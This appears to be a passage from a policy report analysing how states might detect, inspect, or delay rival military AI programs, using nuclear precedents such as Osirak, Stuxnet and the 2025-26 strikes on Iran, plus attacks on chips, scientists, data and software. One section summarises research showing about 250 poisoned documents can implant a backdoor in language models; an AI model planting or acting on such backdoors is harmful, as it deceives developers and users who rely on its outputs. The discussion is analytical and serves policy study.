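A trained model cannot threaten a submarine fleet without the sensors, data links and attack submarines already described. A's owner would also have to test the whole system at sea before relying on it in a first strike would be sensible. Both requirements give a rival more chances to notice A after training ends.

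B would be even harder to conceal at this stage. Other countries, and even amateur astronomers, track satellites, so Russia could count how many passed over its missile bases and how often. If B needed a new image every six minutes, its owner would have to launch many satellites, and Russia would probably see the gap between images shrinking long before B worked well. A defender might discover C by finding an intruder in a military network, although a successful intruder might remain there undetected for years.

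Whether these signs come in time depends on what the threatened government plans to do. Suppose A's developers need two years to train a good model, one year to test it at sea and four years to fit out ships and sensors. A rival that discovers A during the sea trials is too late to corrupt the training data, and the navy will have backup copies of the model. But the rival still has about four years before A can threaten its whole fleet. It could use that time to design decoys, interfere with the sensors, or warn A's owner against following the rival's missile submarines.

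Rivals would get the shortest warning of the most dangerous programs. A navy with few attack submarines and no seabed microphones would have to buy more submarines and install microphones, and its rivals would notice. The United States already has the submarines and microphones it needs, so it could add the AI to its existing network as a software upgrade and test it during exercises it holds anyway. China and Russia might see no new ships, cables or buildings before the system was ready.

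### What inspectors could establish

If a government cannot see enough from outside, it can ask to send inspectors, who could establish some facts about an AI program quite reliably. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size. Inspectors can check the chips and power that large training runs use, and data centers could keep records of how they used their chips. Daley presents the agreement as a way to reduce surprise, and it would not limit how capable anyone's AI could become.

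A country that expects a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join even this modest bargain, because it would lose by warning its rival. The size of a training run could also become a poor guide to a model's capability, because developers can now make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer. And A would need so little computing that it would fall far below any plausible threshold.

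Inspectors would have to test A to learn how good it was. But testing whether it could find British submarines would require recordings of them, and by supplying these Britain would give A's owner the training data it lacked. The owner could also present an older, weaker model, so although a good result would prove that A was dangerous, a bad one would prove only that the tested copy was not.

Daley is particularly concerned that closer monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Records of when a data center was busy might reveal how quickly a country could expand its computing in a crisis, and AI tools make this easier to infer. The country under inspection therefore shares less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Its critics abroad then demand more access, and the country worries even more about spying. For A, the records might show when the navy held exercises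 or which recordings it considered most valuable.

His remedy is to design monitoring that reveals only whether a country is keeping the agreement and that lets the country check what inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the method would work across a whole agreement against a determined government.

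No method would remove all doubt. A British government that feared A could always suspect that inspectors had missed a naval computer. Governments would still have to decide how much doubt they could accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number followed from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

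Sometimes a country has its own reasons to accept inspections. In the 1960s, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants. But they also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack. A's owner might have a similar interest in reassuring Britain, but inspectors would have no equivalent of a uranium stock to measure.

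It could offer limits on the equipment that A needs. The two navies could agree to keep attack submarines and seabed microphones out of the waters where Britain's missile submarines patrol, but Britain would first have to say where those waters were. A larger forbidden area would reveal less about the patrols, though it would be harder to police. B's owner could accept a limit on how many imaging satellites it operates, and other countries could count them from the ground without inspecting the computers.

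## What attacks on hardware achieve

A government that has identified a dangerous program can try to destroy its equipment. Israel and the United States have attacked nuclear equipment in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and the results give some idea of how much time such attacks gain. Reactors and enrichment plants are scarce and slow to build, so if destroying them gains only a few months, destroying a room full of computers will probably gain less.

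### Iraq's reactor, 1981

France sold Iraq the Osiraq reactor, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, before it had started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, but historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects. Iraq had no covert nuclear weapons program before the raid and started one because of it. But without the reactor, Iraq had to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The new program was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, where the reactor had stood, and by 1987 Iraq had begun working on the weapon itself.

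Amos Yadlin, who flew in the raid and later headed Israeli military intelligence, argues instead that Iraq and Syria never fully resumed their programs after Israel attacked them. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* quotes him but disputes his claim about Iraq, citing what inspectors found there after the 1991 Gulf War.

The reactor was also poorly equipped to make plutonium for weapons, and Iraq would probably have lost its fuel supply if anyone had caught it trying. So the raid closed a route that was not very promising. Yadlin's side can still point out that Iraq had no bomb in 1991, when war and inspections ended its program. If Saddam would have sought a bomb anyway, the raid may have delayed him just long enough. But the war and inspections came only because he invaded Kuwait, which nobody could have planned on in 1981.

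### Syria's reactor, 2007

In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor near Deir ez-Zor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. The director of the CIA said the following year that the reactor could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs within a year of starting up. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and cleared the site, and nobody has publicly confirmed that it built another.

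*Seeking the Bomb*, a book on how states pursue nuclear weapons, describes Syria's program as ultimately thwarted. The opinion column *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025) claims that the strike on Syria's reactor delayed the country's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them. Both may be true, since a government can keep its ambitions long after losing its only reactor. Syria is still the best case for attacking hardware, because its program depended on one building and a foreign supplier.

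It is impossible to say how much delay the strike on Syria's reactor caused by itself. Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, and in 2014 the Islamic State captured the area where the reactor had stood. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, notes that less radical solutions than an attack may emerge over time. A hostile regime may fall, or outside powers may persuade it to give up its program, as Libya did. An attack can gain time for such a change, but the chance that one will happen is also a reason to wait.

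### Stuxnet

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, which raises the share of the type needed for a bomb. The Stuxnet worm changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, until some of them broke. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, says the worm left nearly 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges unusable. MIRI's essay gives the same share, about 11 percent. David Albright, a former United Nations inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, also estimated the loss at about 1,000. He thought Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but not the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium.

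Estimates of how long Stuxnet and other cyberattacks delayed Iran's nuclear program vary widely. Some officials in the Obama administration believed the attacks had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist quoted by the Cato Institute, thinks Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate". Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

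Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, is more skeptical. She calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and finds that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. She thinks that, in hindsight, it may even have benefited Iran. An attack could help its victim by revealing a weakness while there is still time to fix it.

A rough calculation supports the skeptics. If all 9,000 centrifuges had been running and 1,000 had stayed out of service for a whole year, Iran would have lost 11 percent of a year's output, or about 40 days' worth. An estimate of 18 months has to include the centrifuges that Iran would have added if Stuxnet had not disrupted the plant, and nobody can observe those. The stockpile grew, but that doesn't settle the question either, because it might have grown faster without the attack.

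### Iran's enrichment plants since 2025

Israel and the United States did far more damage with bombs than Stuxnet did. Albright's institute estimated that the June 2025 strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). That is more than 20 times the number Stuxnet broke.

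Before the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would need about nine months to a year, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), so the attack added roughly six months. The two countries went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, and bombed it until a truce on April 7, but in early May the estimate had not changed.

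The main reason is that Iran had already done most of the enrichment. Before the June strikes it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, thinks that would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Most of the uranium probably survived. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* cites an estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and perhaps 80 at Fordow, though nobody has confirmed the second figure.

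*Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates how much Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium shortens the time it needs to produce enough for a bomb. One bomb needs about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. If Iran still has its 60 percent uranium and enough hidden centrifuges, it could install the centrifuges in about six weeks and enrich enough uranium for one bomb in another five to ten days. Allowing for uncertainty, CSIS puts the total at one to three months. If Iran lost the 60 percent uranium or can't reach it, producing enough for one bomb would take at least six to twelve months. These figures cover only producing the uranium, whereas the American estimates include building the bomb.

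President Trump made a similar point in July 2026. When a reporter asked whether Iran had moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz, he replied, "We follow the material, that's where the action is" (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*).

Assessments of the damage to Iran's nuclear sites agree more closely than estimates of how long the strikes delayed its nuclear program. Five months after the June strikes, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* found the three main sites largely destroyed, with little significant activity since. In late October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair any damaged facility, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed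 Bombed Nuclear Sites*.

The Jerusalem Post reports that the 2026 strikes did little new damage to enrichment plants and concentrated on places where Iran might turn enriched uranium into a weapon. Albright's institute thinks they set that work back significantly, partly because they killed key personnel (Vilches Arguello (2026), in *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*, summarizes its findings). This is a more favorable verdict than the American agencies' unchanged estimate of how long Iran would need to finish a bomb, but the two are hard to compare because the institute judged only the damage to weaponization work.

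Outsiders also know less about Iran's program than they did before the attacks. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have visited the Bushehr power station but no other Iranian facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that some centrifuges probably survived.

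Satellite images from 2026 show Iran digging tunnels unusually fast at another site, between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. The site's purpose is unclear, but Albright's institute does not rule out a nuclear one (The Times of Israel, *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites*, 2026).

By November 2026, about 17 months after the June 2025 strikes, there was no public evidence that Iran had built a bomb. This doesn't contradict the estimate of nine months to a year, which counts from the day Iran decides to build one. Fear of another attack may have kept Iran from deciding to, or from repairing plants that satellites watch every day. If so, the threat of more bombing has delayed a bomb longer than the loss of the centrifuges did. A navy that moved its computers to another building would have less reason to fear another attack, because the move might go unnoticed.

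### What the nuclear cases have in common

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann examine whether bombing nuclear facilities has affected proliferation across the historical cases. The effect is hard to isolate because many of the attacks took place during wars that disrupted the programs anyway. For example, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s, and the first of them did not start up until 2011. But the German company building them had already stopped work after Iran's 1979 revolution.

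The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that the record does not support claims that air strikes always achieve what the attacker wants. A limited attack may halt a program for a while, but it may also lead a state with advanced nuclear skills to work harder and in secret, and may leave the attacker feeling safer than it is.

This fits the contrast between Syria, which could hardly build a reactor without help, and Iraq, which found another route. A country able to build a superhuman submarine-finder would be more like Iraq, and the United States or China would be far better at rebuilding than Iraq was. A small AI project could also fairly easily absorb an increase in money and staff like Iraq's. A navy with 50 engineers on Program A, the submarine-finder, might have 500 after an attack.

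### Why computers are easier to replace

Each reactor is built to order, which takes years. Centrifuges are made in larger numbers, but few countries can make them. In its longer scenario, CSIS assumes that Iran can now make only 75 to 100 a month. At that rate, replacing all 22,000 would take 18 to 24 years, though one bomb needs far fewer. Factories make AI chips in the millions, and a chip can switch from running a shopping website to training a sonar model within a week.

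The trained model is even easier to protect, because a navy can keep identical copies in ten safes and restart from any of them. Like the model, Iran's enriched uranium takes expensive equipment to produce, and in both cases the owner needs less of that equipment afterwards. But Iran cannot copy its uranium, and moving hundreds of kilograms of it could attract attention.

Suppose a narrow program uses 2,000 of a country's one million advanced chips, which is probably more than Program A or Program B, the launcher-tracker, would need. At about $31,000 each, the price used earlier for Nvidia's H100, the program's chips cost about $62 million.

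If an attacker destroys all 2,000 chips on day 40 of a 60-day training run, and the developers have been saving a copy of the partly trained model at another site every six hours, they lose at most six hours of training. If they then need three weeks to take over 2,000 chips from commercial data centers and set them up, the run finishes about three weeks late. Without a copy, they would also have to repeat the first 40 days.

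If the attacker found and destroyed the replacements every 30 days, the developers would get only nine days of training between attacks, and the run would finish nine weeks late instead of three. To cause that delay, the attacker would have to find and successfully strike three sites, and the strikes would destroy only 0.6 percent of the country's chips. The developers could also shorten each interruption by preparing the next site in advance.

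Destroying chips everywhere would not help much either, until almost none were left:

| Share of the country's chips destroyed | Chips left | Share of the remaining chips the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (only the program's own) | 998,000 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 500,000 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 100,000 | 2% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 20% |

To leave the program with fewer than 2,000 chips, the attacker would have to destroy more than 99.8 percent of the country's supply. That would mean striking nearly all of its commercial data centers, which would be hard to present as a limited attack.

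The example assumes that the country is rich and that its government can quickly take chips suited to the work from private companies. A state with only 10,000 advanced chips is in the last row of the table even before an attack, and export controls could make destroyed chips hard to replace. Attacks on chips are therefore more promising against a country like North Korea than against China or the United States, whose programs other nuclear powers have more reason to fear.

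### Where hardware is still a bottleneck

Military programs need more than chips. Because A's developers could not upload secret submarine recordings to a rented data center, they would need a guarded building, a network with no outside connections, and technicians with security clearances. If fitting out such a building took six months, destroying the old one would delay the program by six months even if new chips arrived in three weeks. A navy that expected sabotage could avoid most of this delay by keeping a second building ready, which would be cheap compared with a submarine.

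Sensors are harder to duplicate. Seabed microphones need long cables and specialized ships to lay them, and the US Navy has only one purpose-built cable ship, which entered service in 1984. Losing the microphones would hurt A both before training, when the navy needs to collect recordings, and afterward, when the model needs fresh sound to find anything. B depends just as much on its satellites, because more chips could not make up for missing images. If B lost half its satellites, the six-minute gap between images in the earlier example would grow to about 12 minutes, and the area where a launcher could be hiding would grow from about 50 to about 200 square kilometers.

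For Program C, the network-breaker, computing power can be a bottleneck, but only if its builder trains a leading general model from scratch. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about ten weeks on 200,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed, and about 20 years on 2,000 of them.

A builder that lost those 200,000 chips would have to replace a fifth of the country's supply. It would also need to link the new chips together and find about 250 megawatts of power to run them. Large electrical transformers are slow to replace, so wrecking the power supply might cause a longer delay than wrecking the chips.

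But this opportunity ends when training does. Adapting the finished model for hacking might take 1 percent of the original computing, which 2,000 chips could supply in about ten weeks. C is then as easy to move and replace as the program in the example. A government that starts from an existing commercial model never needs the large training run. If it trains its own model, an attacker would have to strike during the general model's training, before even its developers knew how good it would be at breaking into networks.

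## Attacks on researchers, data and software

Attacks on a narrow program's people or data might cause longer delays than attacks on its chips. A rich country can replace the computers within weeks, but it can't buy 20 years of experience in listening for submarines, or a recording of one that sailed last winter. Software is another possible target, because a hidden error in the code would remain even if the program moved to another building.

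### Killing scientists

Governments have attacked weapons scientists since the Second World War. In the Georgia Tech article *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, two political scientists draw on nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They conclude that such attacks may delay a program but are unlikely to end it, and may make the targeted government more determined.

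In the early 1960s, German engineers were helping Egypt build rockets that could reach Israel. Israeli agents sent parcel bombs that killed five Egyptian workers and badly injured a German secretary. In 1963 Swiss police arrested two agents for threatening an engineer's daughter, and the scandal helped force out the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Most of the Germans left Egypt over the next few years, partly because West Germany offered them jobs at home.

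Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery engineer, was designing an enormous gun for Iraq when someone shot him dead in Brussels in March 1990. Many people suspect Israel, but no court has convicted anyone. Iraq never finished the gun, but it is hard to say how much difference Bull's death made, because British customs officers seized parts of the barrel a few weeks after the killing and Iraq invaded Kuwait that summer.

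Egypt and Iraq relied on foreigners in these cases, whereas Iran trained most of its own nuclear scientists. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four people connected with Iran's nuclear program, and in November 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led its secret weapons work. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani survived a car bomb in 2010 and, as Tobey (2020) notes, went on to head Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six killings before June 2025 and considers those losses manageable in the long term. (The Georgia Tech article counts ten since 2007, presumably by a broader definition.)

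The killings may also have provoked retaliation. In February 2012, bombers targeted Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia. Israel blamed Iran, which denied involvement. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20 percent and restricted inspections. Legislators had already been working on the bill, and American sanctions gave them another motive, so the killing may only have sped up its passage. By April 2021, after further sabotage at Natanz, Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, and this material later survived the bombing of its plants.

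In June 2025 Israel killed many more scientists at once and openly took responsibility. The institute identified 19 dead, including 11 whom the Israeli military had named. Those 11 averaged 60 years old, and nine of them had worked on Amad, the weapons project that Iran officially ended in about 2003. The attacks also killed relatives, and one prominent AI expert may have died only because a neighboring building exploded. Israel threatened on social media to kill other scientists if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it destroyed a copy of Iran's archive of weapons designs. The institute expects Iran to recover much more slowly than it did after the earlier killings.

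Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that losing these scientists had set Iran back by "quite a number of years", according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. The attacks continued in the 2026 war. An Israeli security source quoted in *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe* (Salem and Shalev, 2026) says that libraries, archives and the people who could replace the dead are all targets. Yet in the same report Nicole Grajewski, a nuclear specialist at Sciences Po, estimates that Iran could still make a simple bomb within one to two years if the war stopped.

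Both estimates could be right. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* points out that rebuilding a nuclear program and obtaining one weapon take different amounts of time. Iran might need many years to replace its experienced designers and still be able to make a crude bomb with the people it has. Similarly, losing the senior staff of Program A, the submarine-finder, might prevent a navy from improving it for years without stopping the navy from using the version it already has.

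### Recruiting and protecting replacements

Fear could discourage recruits even if a government can fill every vacancy. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst quoted in Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market*, expects Iran to appoint successors but thinks the lost experience will be hard to replace and the successors may be less willing to work on weapons. Danny Citrinowicz, a former Israeli intelligence officer, says the surviving scientists are as committed to the government as before. He is quoted in *Iran Moved Its Remaining Nuclear Scientists to Safe Locations After Israeli Assassinations*, an article in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz that relays a report from The Telegraph.

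According to an Iranian official quoted in the same article, most of the survivors have moved into guarded houses, and people with no connection to the nuclear program have taken over their university teaching. This protects the scientists but may slow the training of the next generation. Iran also hanged one of its nuclear scientists for allegedly helping Israel find his colleagues. A program could therefore lose more people to suspicion of informers than to the original attack.

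Israeli experts say that every key Iranian scientist has at least one deputy. To see how much this helps, suppose A needs six kinds of expertise. If it has one expert in each field, losing anyone leaves a gap. If it has two in each and three of the twelve die or resign at random, the chance that some field loses both is about 27 percent. With three in each, the chance that three random losses wipe out a field is below 1 percent. The protection is weaker when the experts work in one building or when a rival knows who can replace whom.

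Secrecy makes it harder to keep deputies who could take over from key researchers. The institute thinks only a few Iranians knew how the most sensitive parts of the weapons program fitted together, because Iran was so afraid of leaks. A navy might likewise let only a few people see all of A, which would make the navy more vulnerable to losing them.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Good records cannot fully replace experienced people. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs that simplified the physics, and they had learned when to trust the results by working for years alongside experienced colleagues. People cannot fully put this kind of skill, called *tacit knowledge*, into words, and they pass it on mostly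 through practice.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also studied how the bomb spread to other countries. Soviet scientists had a description of the American design from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and some British scientists had helped build the American bomb, but both countries still needed years to make their own. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons if a generation of designers retired without training successors.

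In 2003, as Iran was shrinking and hiding the Amad project, its weapons scientists discussed how to preserve their knowledge. Masoud Alimohammadi urged colleagues to document all their work and said, "We should not lose quality staff." He was the first of the scientists to die in the 2010 attacks. Documentation was also a risk, because Israel stole much of the archive in 2018 and learned what Iran had done.

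In A's case, tacit knowledge might include recognizing that a faint tone comes from a faulty microphone rather than a submarine's pump, or that an old recording has the wrong label. AI could make a navy less dependent on the people who know such things. Each time an analyst labels a recording, a model can learn part of the analyst's judgment, and the navy can copy that model. AI assistants can also explain badly documented code to a newcomer. If AI companies are close to automating their own research, as the employees claimed in their July 2026 letter, much of the programming in A would no longer depend on particular people.

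A model learns only from the cases experts have labeled. After a rival fits its submarines with a new propeller, someone must work out which unfamiliar sounds belong to it, and an AI assistant can't go to sea to find out. Program C, the network-breaker, would probably depend least on individuals, because AI can attack a replica network thousands of times and see at once whether each attempt worked. Program B, the launcher-tracker, would be in between, since satellites provide new images every day but analysts still have to tell real launchers from decoys.

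### The bombing of an Iranian AI center

An airstrike on April 6, 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, hit a computing center at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The university reported in an open letter that the attack destroyed servers and research data collected over decades (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). Staff at its AI center had spent two years training models in Persian, according to Middle East Eye.

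Al Jazeera's *A Strike at the Heart of Sharif University in Tehran* (2026) found the damage still visible in satellite images from June 12. The university estimated its losses from the war at about $53 million. Its president believes the attackers wanted to keep Iran from mastering AI, while the United States and Israel say their campaign targeted Iran's military capabilities.

The damage spread beyond AI research. News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) cites Iranian media reports that the center supported thousands of other digital services. AP's *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026) quotes a professor who said all the university's web services had gone down. Students were taking their courses online at the time.

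An Iranian university asking for foreign support may stress its losses, but the government has reason to minimize them because it wants to look undefeated in the war. Iran's first vice president, quoted in The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026), wrote that the country's knowledge "is not embedded in concrete to be destroyed by bombs". Iran's state-run PressTV claims in *‘Stronger than before’* (2026) that a laser institute bombed on April 3 resumed work within days. How much the strike on Sharif delayed the university's AI research depends largely on whether it had copies of its data and models elsewhere.

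### Why submarine recordings and launcher images are scarce

A navy can record its own submarines whenever it likes, but it has to wait for a rival's to come within range. It must then identify the boat, perhaps from satellite images of it leaving port. The sound also changes with the boat's speed and depth, the water's temperature and the shape of the seabed, so one good recording isn't enough to train a model to recognize the same boat in other conditions.

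Suppose a British missile submarine goes on patrol four times a year and a rival manages to record one patrol in four. The rival would gain one patrol's worth of recordings a year, so if it lost a collection from 20 patrols, it would need 20 years to replace it. More microphones could shorten this, but they couldn't recover the sounds of submarines that no longer sail. (Those sounds would also be less useful. Britain plans to start replacing its missile submarines in the early 2030s, and a rival's recordings of the present class may say little about the next one.)

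Labeled images of missile launchers are scarce for similar reasons. Armies keep the launchers in sheds and tunnels and take them out mostly for exercises. A satellite company can supply another copy of an old photograph, but it can't say whether the launcher in it carried a real missile. That label may have come from a spy or an intercepted message. If B's owner lost its labels, it might need years to work out again what the images showed, even if it still had all of them.

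Destroying the data would still be difficult, because it is easy to copy. An underwater microphone that takes 10,000 measurements a second, at two bytes each, produces about 630 gigabytes a year. A hundred of them would produce about 630 terabytes in ten years, which fits on 32 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. A navy could keep a second set in a safe at another base. It might hesitate to make many copies, since a spy could steal any of them, but one copy that nobody can reach from the first site is enough for the data to survive most attacks.

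### Poisoned training data

A saboteur who can't destroy data might corrupt it instead. *Data poisoning* means putting harmful examples into the data a model learns from. Researchers used to assume that poisoning a model required controlling a certain percentage of its data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. They included documents in the training text that were designed to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular phrase.

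About 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of every size tested. For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the training text. A similar pattern appeared when the fine-tuning data was poisoned, so a model can acquire a backdoor even if its original training was clean.

These results are less alarming for A than they first appear. In the main experiments, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and the results don't show that 250 documents could make a much larger model do something complicated. A model with a backdoor also works normally until it receives the trigger phrase, so its developers would have no reason to stop the project. The experiments used language models, and the same number may not apply to a sonar model.

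Access would be the bigger obstacle. A saboteur would need an insider or a way into an isolated network to add recordings to a navy's archive, whereas anyone can publish a web page that an AI company might collect. A small archive is also easier to check. The 260 billion tokens would fill about 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. If 250 of those were bad and the developers read 10,000 at random, they would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing one. If 250 of 50,000 sonar recordings were bad and analysts checked 1,000 at random, they would have a better than 99 percent chance of seeing at least one, though they would still have to recognize it.

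Britain could mislead A without breaking into anything. Its submarines could sometimes imitate another vessel when they suspected that a rival was listening, so the rival would collect misleading recordings. This would be safer than sabotage because Britain would change only the behavior of its own boats, but it would not affect recordings the rival already had.

C is more exposed to poisoning because the general model behind it would probably be trained on public software code. But other companies train on the same code. A government that poisoned that code to weaken a rival's C could also plant the same backdoor in models that its own hospitals and banks use.

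### Tampering with software

Nearly every AI project uses free, shared software, such as PyTorch, a set of tools for building and training models. In December 2022, someone put a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, and it stole information from the computers of people who installed that version during a five-day period. In a *supply-chain compromise* like this one, the attacker targets a shared component, a supplier or an update, and the victim installs the harmful code along with software it trusts.

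Compromised software can reach far more people than the attacker wants to target. In 2020, investigators found that hackers had tampered with an update to network-management software from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, but the hackers broke into only about 100 companies and nine American federal agencies. The American government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

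Discovering sabotaged software may depend on luck. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to malicious code hidden in XZ Utils, a compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. The code would have let an attacker into computers that used the program, but he found it before most versions of Linux had adopted the tampered release.

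These attackers seem to have wanted access or information. The best-documented attempt to corrupt a weapons program's calculations predates their attacks. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes malware from 2005 that altered the results of high-precision scientific software. It could spread so that computers throughout a facility gave the same wrong answer, and an engineer who checked a result on a nearby computer would not detect the error.

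Symantec's *Fast16* concludes that the malware of that name was designed to corrupt simulations of nuclear weapons. It interfered only when a simulation resembled the compression of uranium in a bomb, so other users of the same software would have noticed nothing. Symantec found that it could tamper with up to ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that the operation lasted some time and that the attackers kept up with the target's software changes. Schneier's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) says the malware was used against Iran and probably came from the United States.

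No public evidence shows how much time Iran lost. Stuxnet left broken centrifuges that could be counted, but a wrong simulation might have wasted an afternoon or misled a team for a year. At least three of the 11 scientists whom the Israeli military named in 2025 were experts in nuclear codes or simulations, so Israel evidently still regarded such expertise as a threat 20 years after fast16.

Project staff can recover from tampering by restoring a clean copy of their software, but they first have to know which copies are clean. If a navy keeps backups for 90 days and the tampering began 200 days ago, every backup contains it. Keeping a few permanent copies offline would solve that problem. The navy could also repeat important calculations on separately bought computers that run different software.

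Testing at sea would expose some errors too. If a corrupted A failed to find the navy's own submarines, its developers would know something was wrong. An error that affected only British submarines would be much harder to discover, because the navy has no British submarines to test A on.

### How the targets compare

The table compares these attacks with an open attack on computers. Its entries are judgments based on the cases and calculations so far, and they assume the target is a capable state.

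| Target | Likely delay | Deniability | Harm to others | Would the victim notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, openly attacked | Weeks for common chips, months for a secure building | Low | High if civilians use the same building | Immediately |
| Researchers | Small if there are deputies, possibly years if a few people hold the knowledge | Low for a series of killings, higher for one unexplained death | Deaths of the researchers, and often of relatives or neighbors | Immediately, but perhaps not that it was an attack |
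| Data, destroyed | Little if a copy survives, years or decades otherwise | Low for bombing, higher for a computer failure | High if other services share the servers | Usually within days |
| Data, corrupted | Months to find the fault and retrain | High | Low in a closed archive, wide in public data | Perhaps never |
| Software | Days if a clean copy exists, months or years if nobody suspects | High | Low if precisely targeted, wide in a shared component | Perhaps not for years |

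Killing researchers might delay a rival's project, but it seems a worse option than the delay alone would suggest. Of the attacks in this section, it is the only one that has to harm people to work, and between nuclear-armed countries it could provoke a dangerous response. Corrupting software or data can do damage that is much harder to see. A saboteur that feared war would have good reason to prefer it, although an attack can't deter a victim that never notices it.

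### Why hidden damage may not deter

A government decides whether to start a project based on how likely it thinks sabotage is to succeed, and that estimate may be far from the true chance. By the earlier calculation, a builder should reject a project worth five times its cost only if it thinks sabotage has more than an 80 percent chance of success. If a rival's hidden sabotage has an 85 percent chance of success but the builder puts it at 10 percent, the sabotage won't deter the builder from starting, though the project will probably fail.

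Failure may not change the builder's mind about the danger of sabotage either. Engineers who saw fast16's false results could reasonably have blamed their design, since weapon designs often fail in simulations. Suppose A's owner initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance of sabotage. If a training run fails 85 percent of the time with sabotage and 50 percent of the time without it, one failure should raise the owner's estimate to about 30 percent. A second failure in a row should raise it to about 42 percent, so the owner would still consider an ordinary fault more likely.

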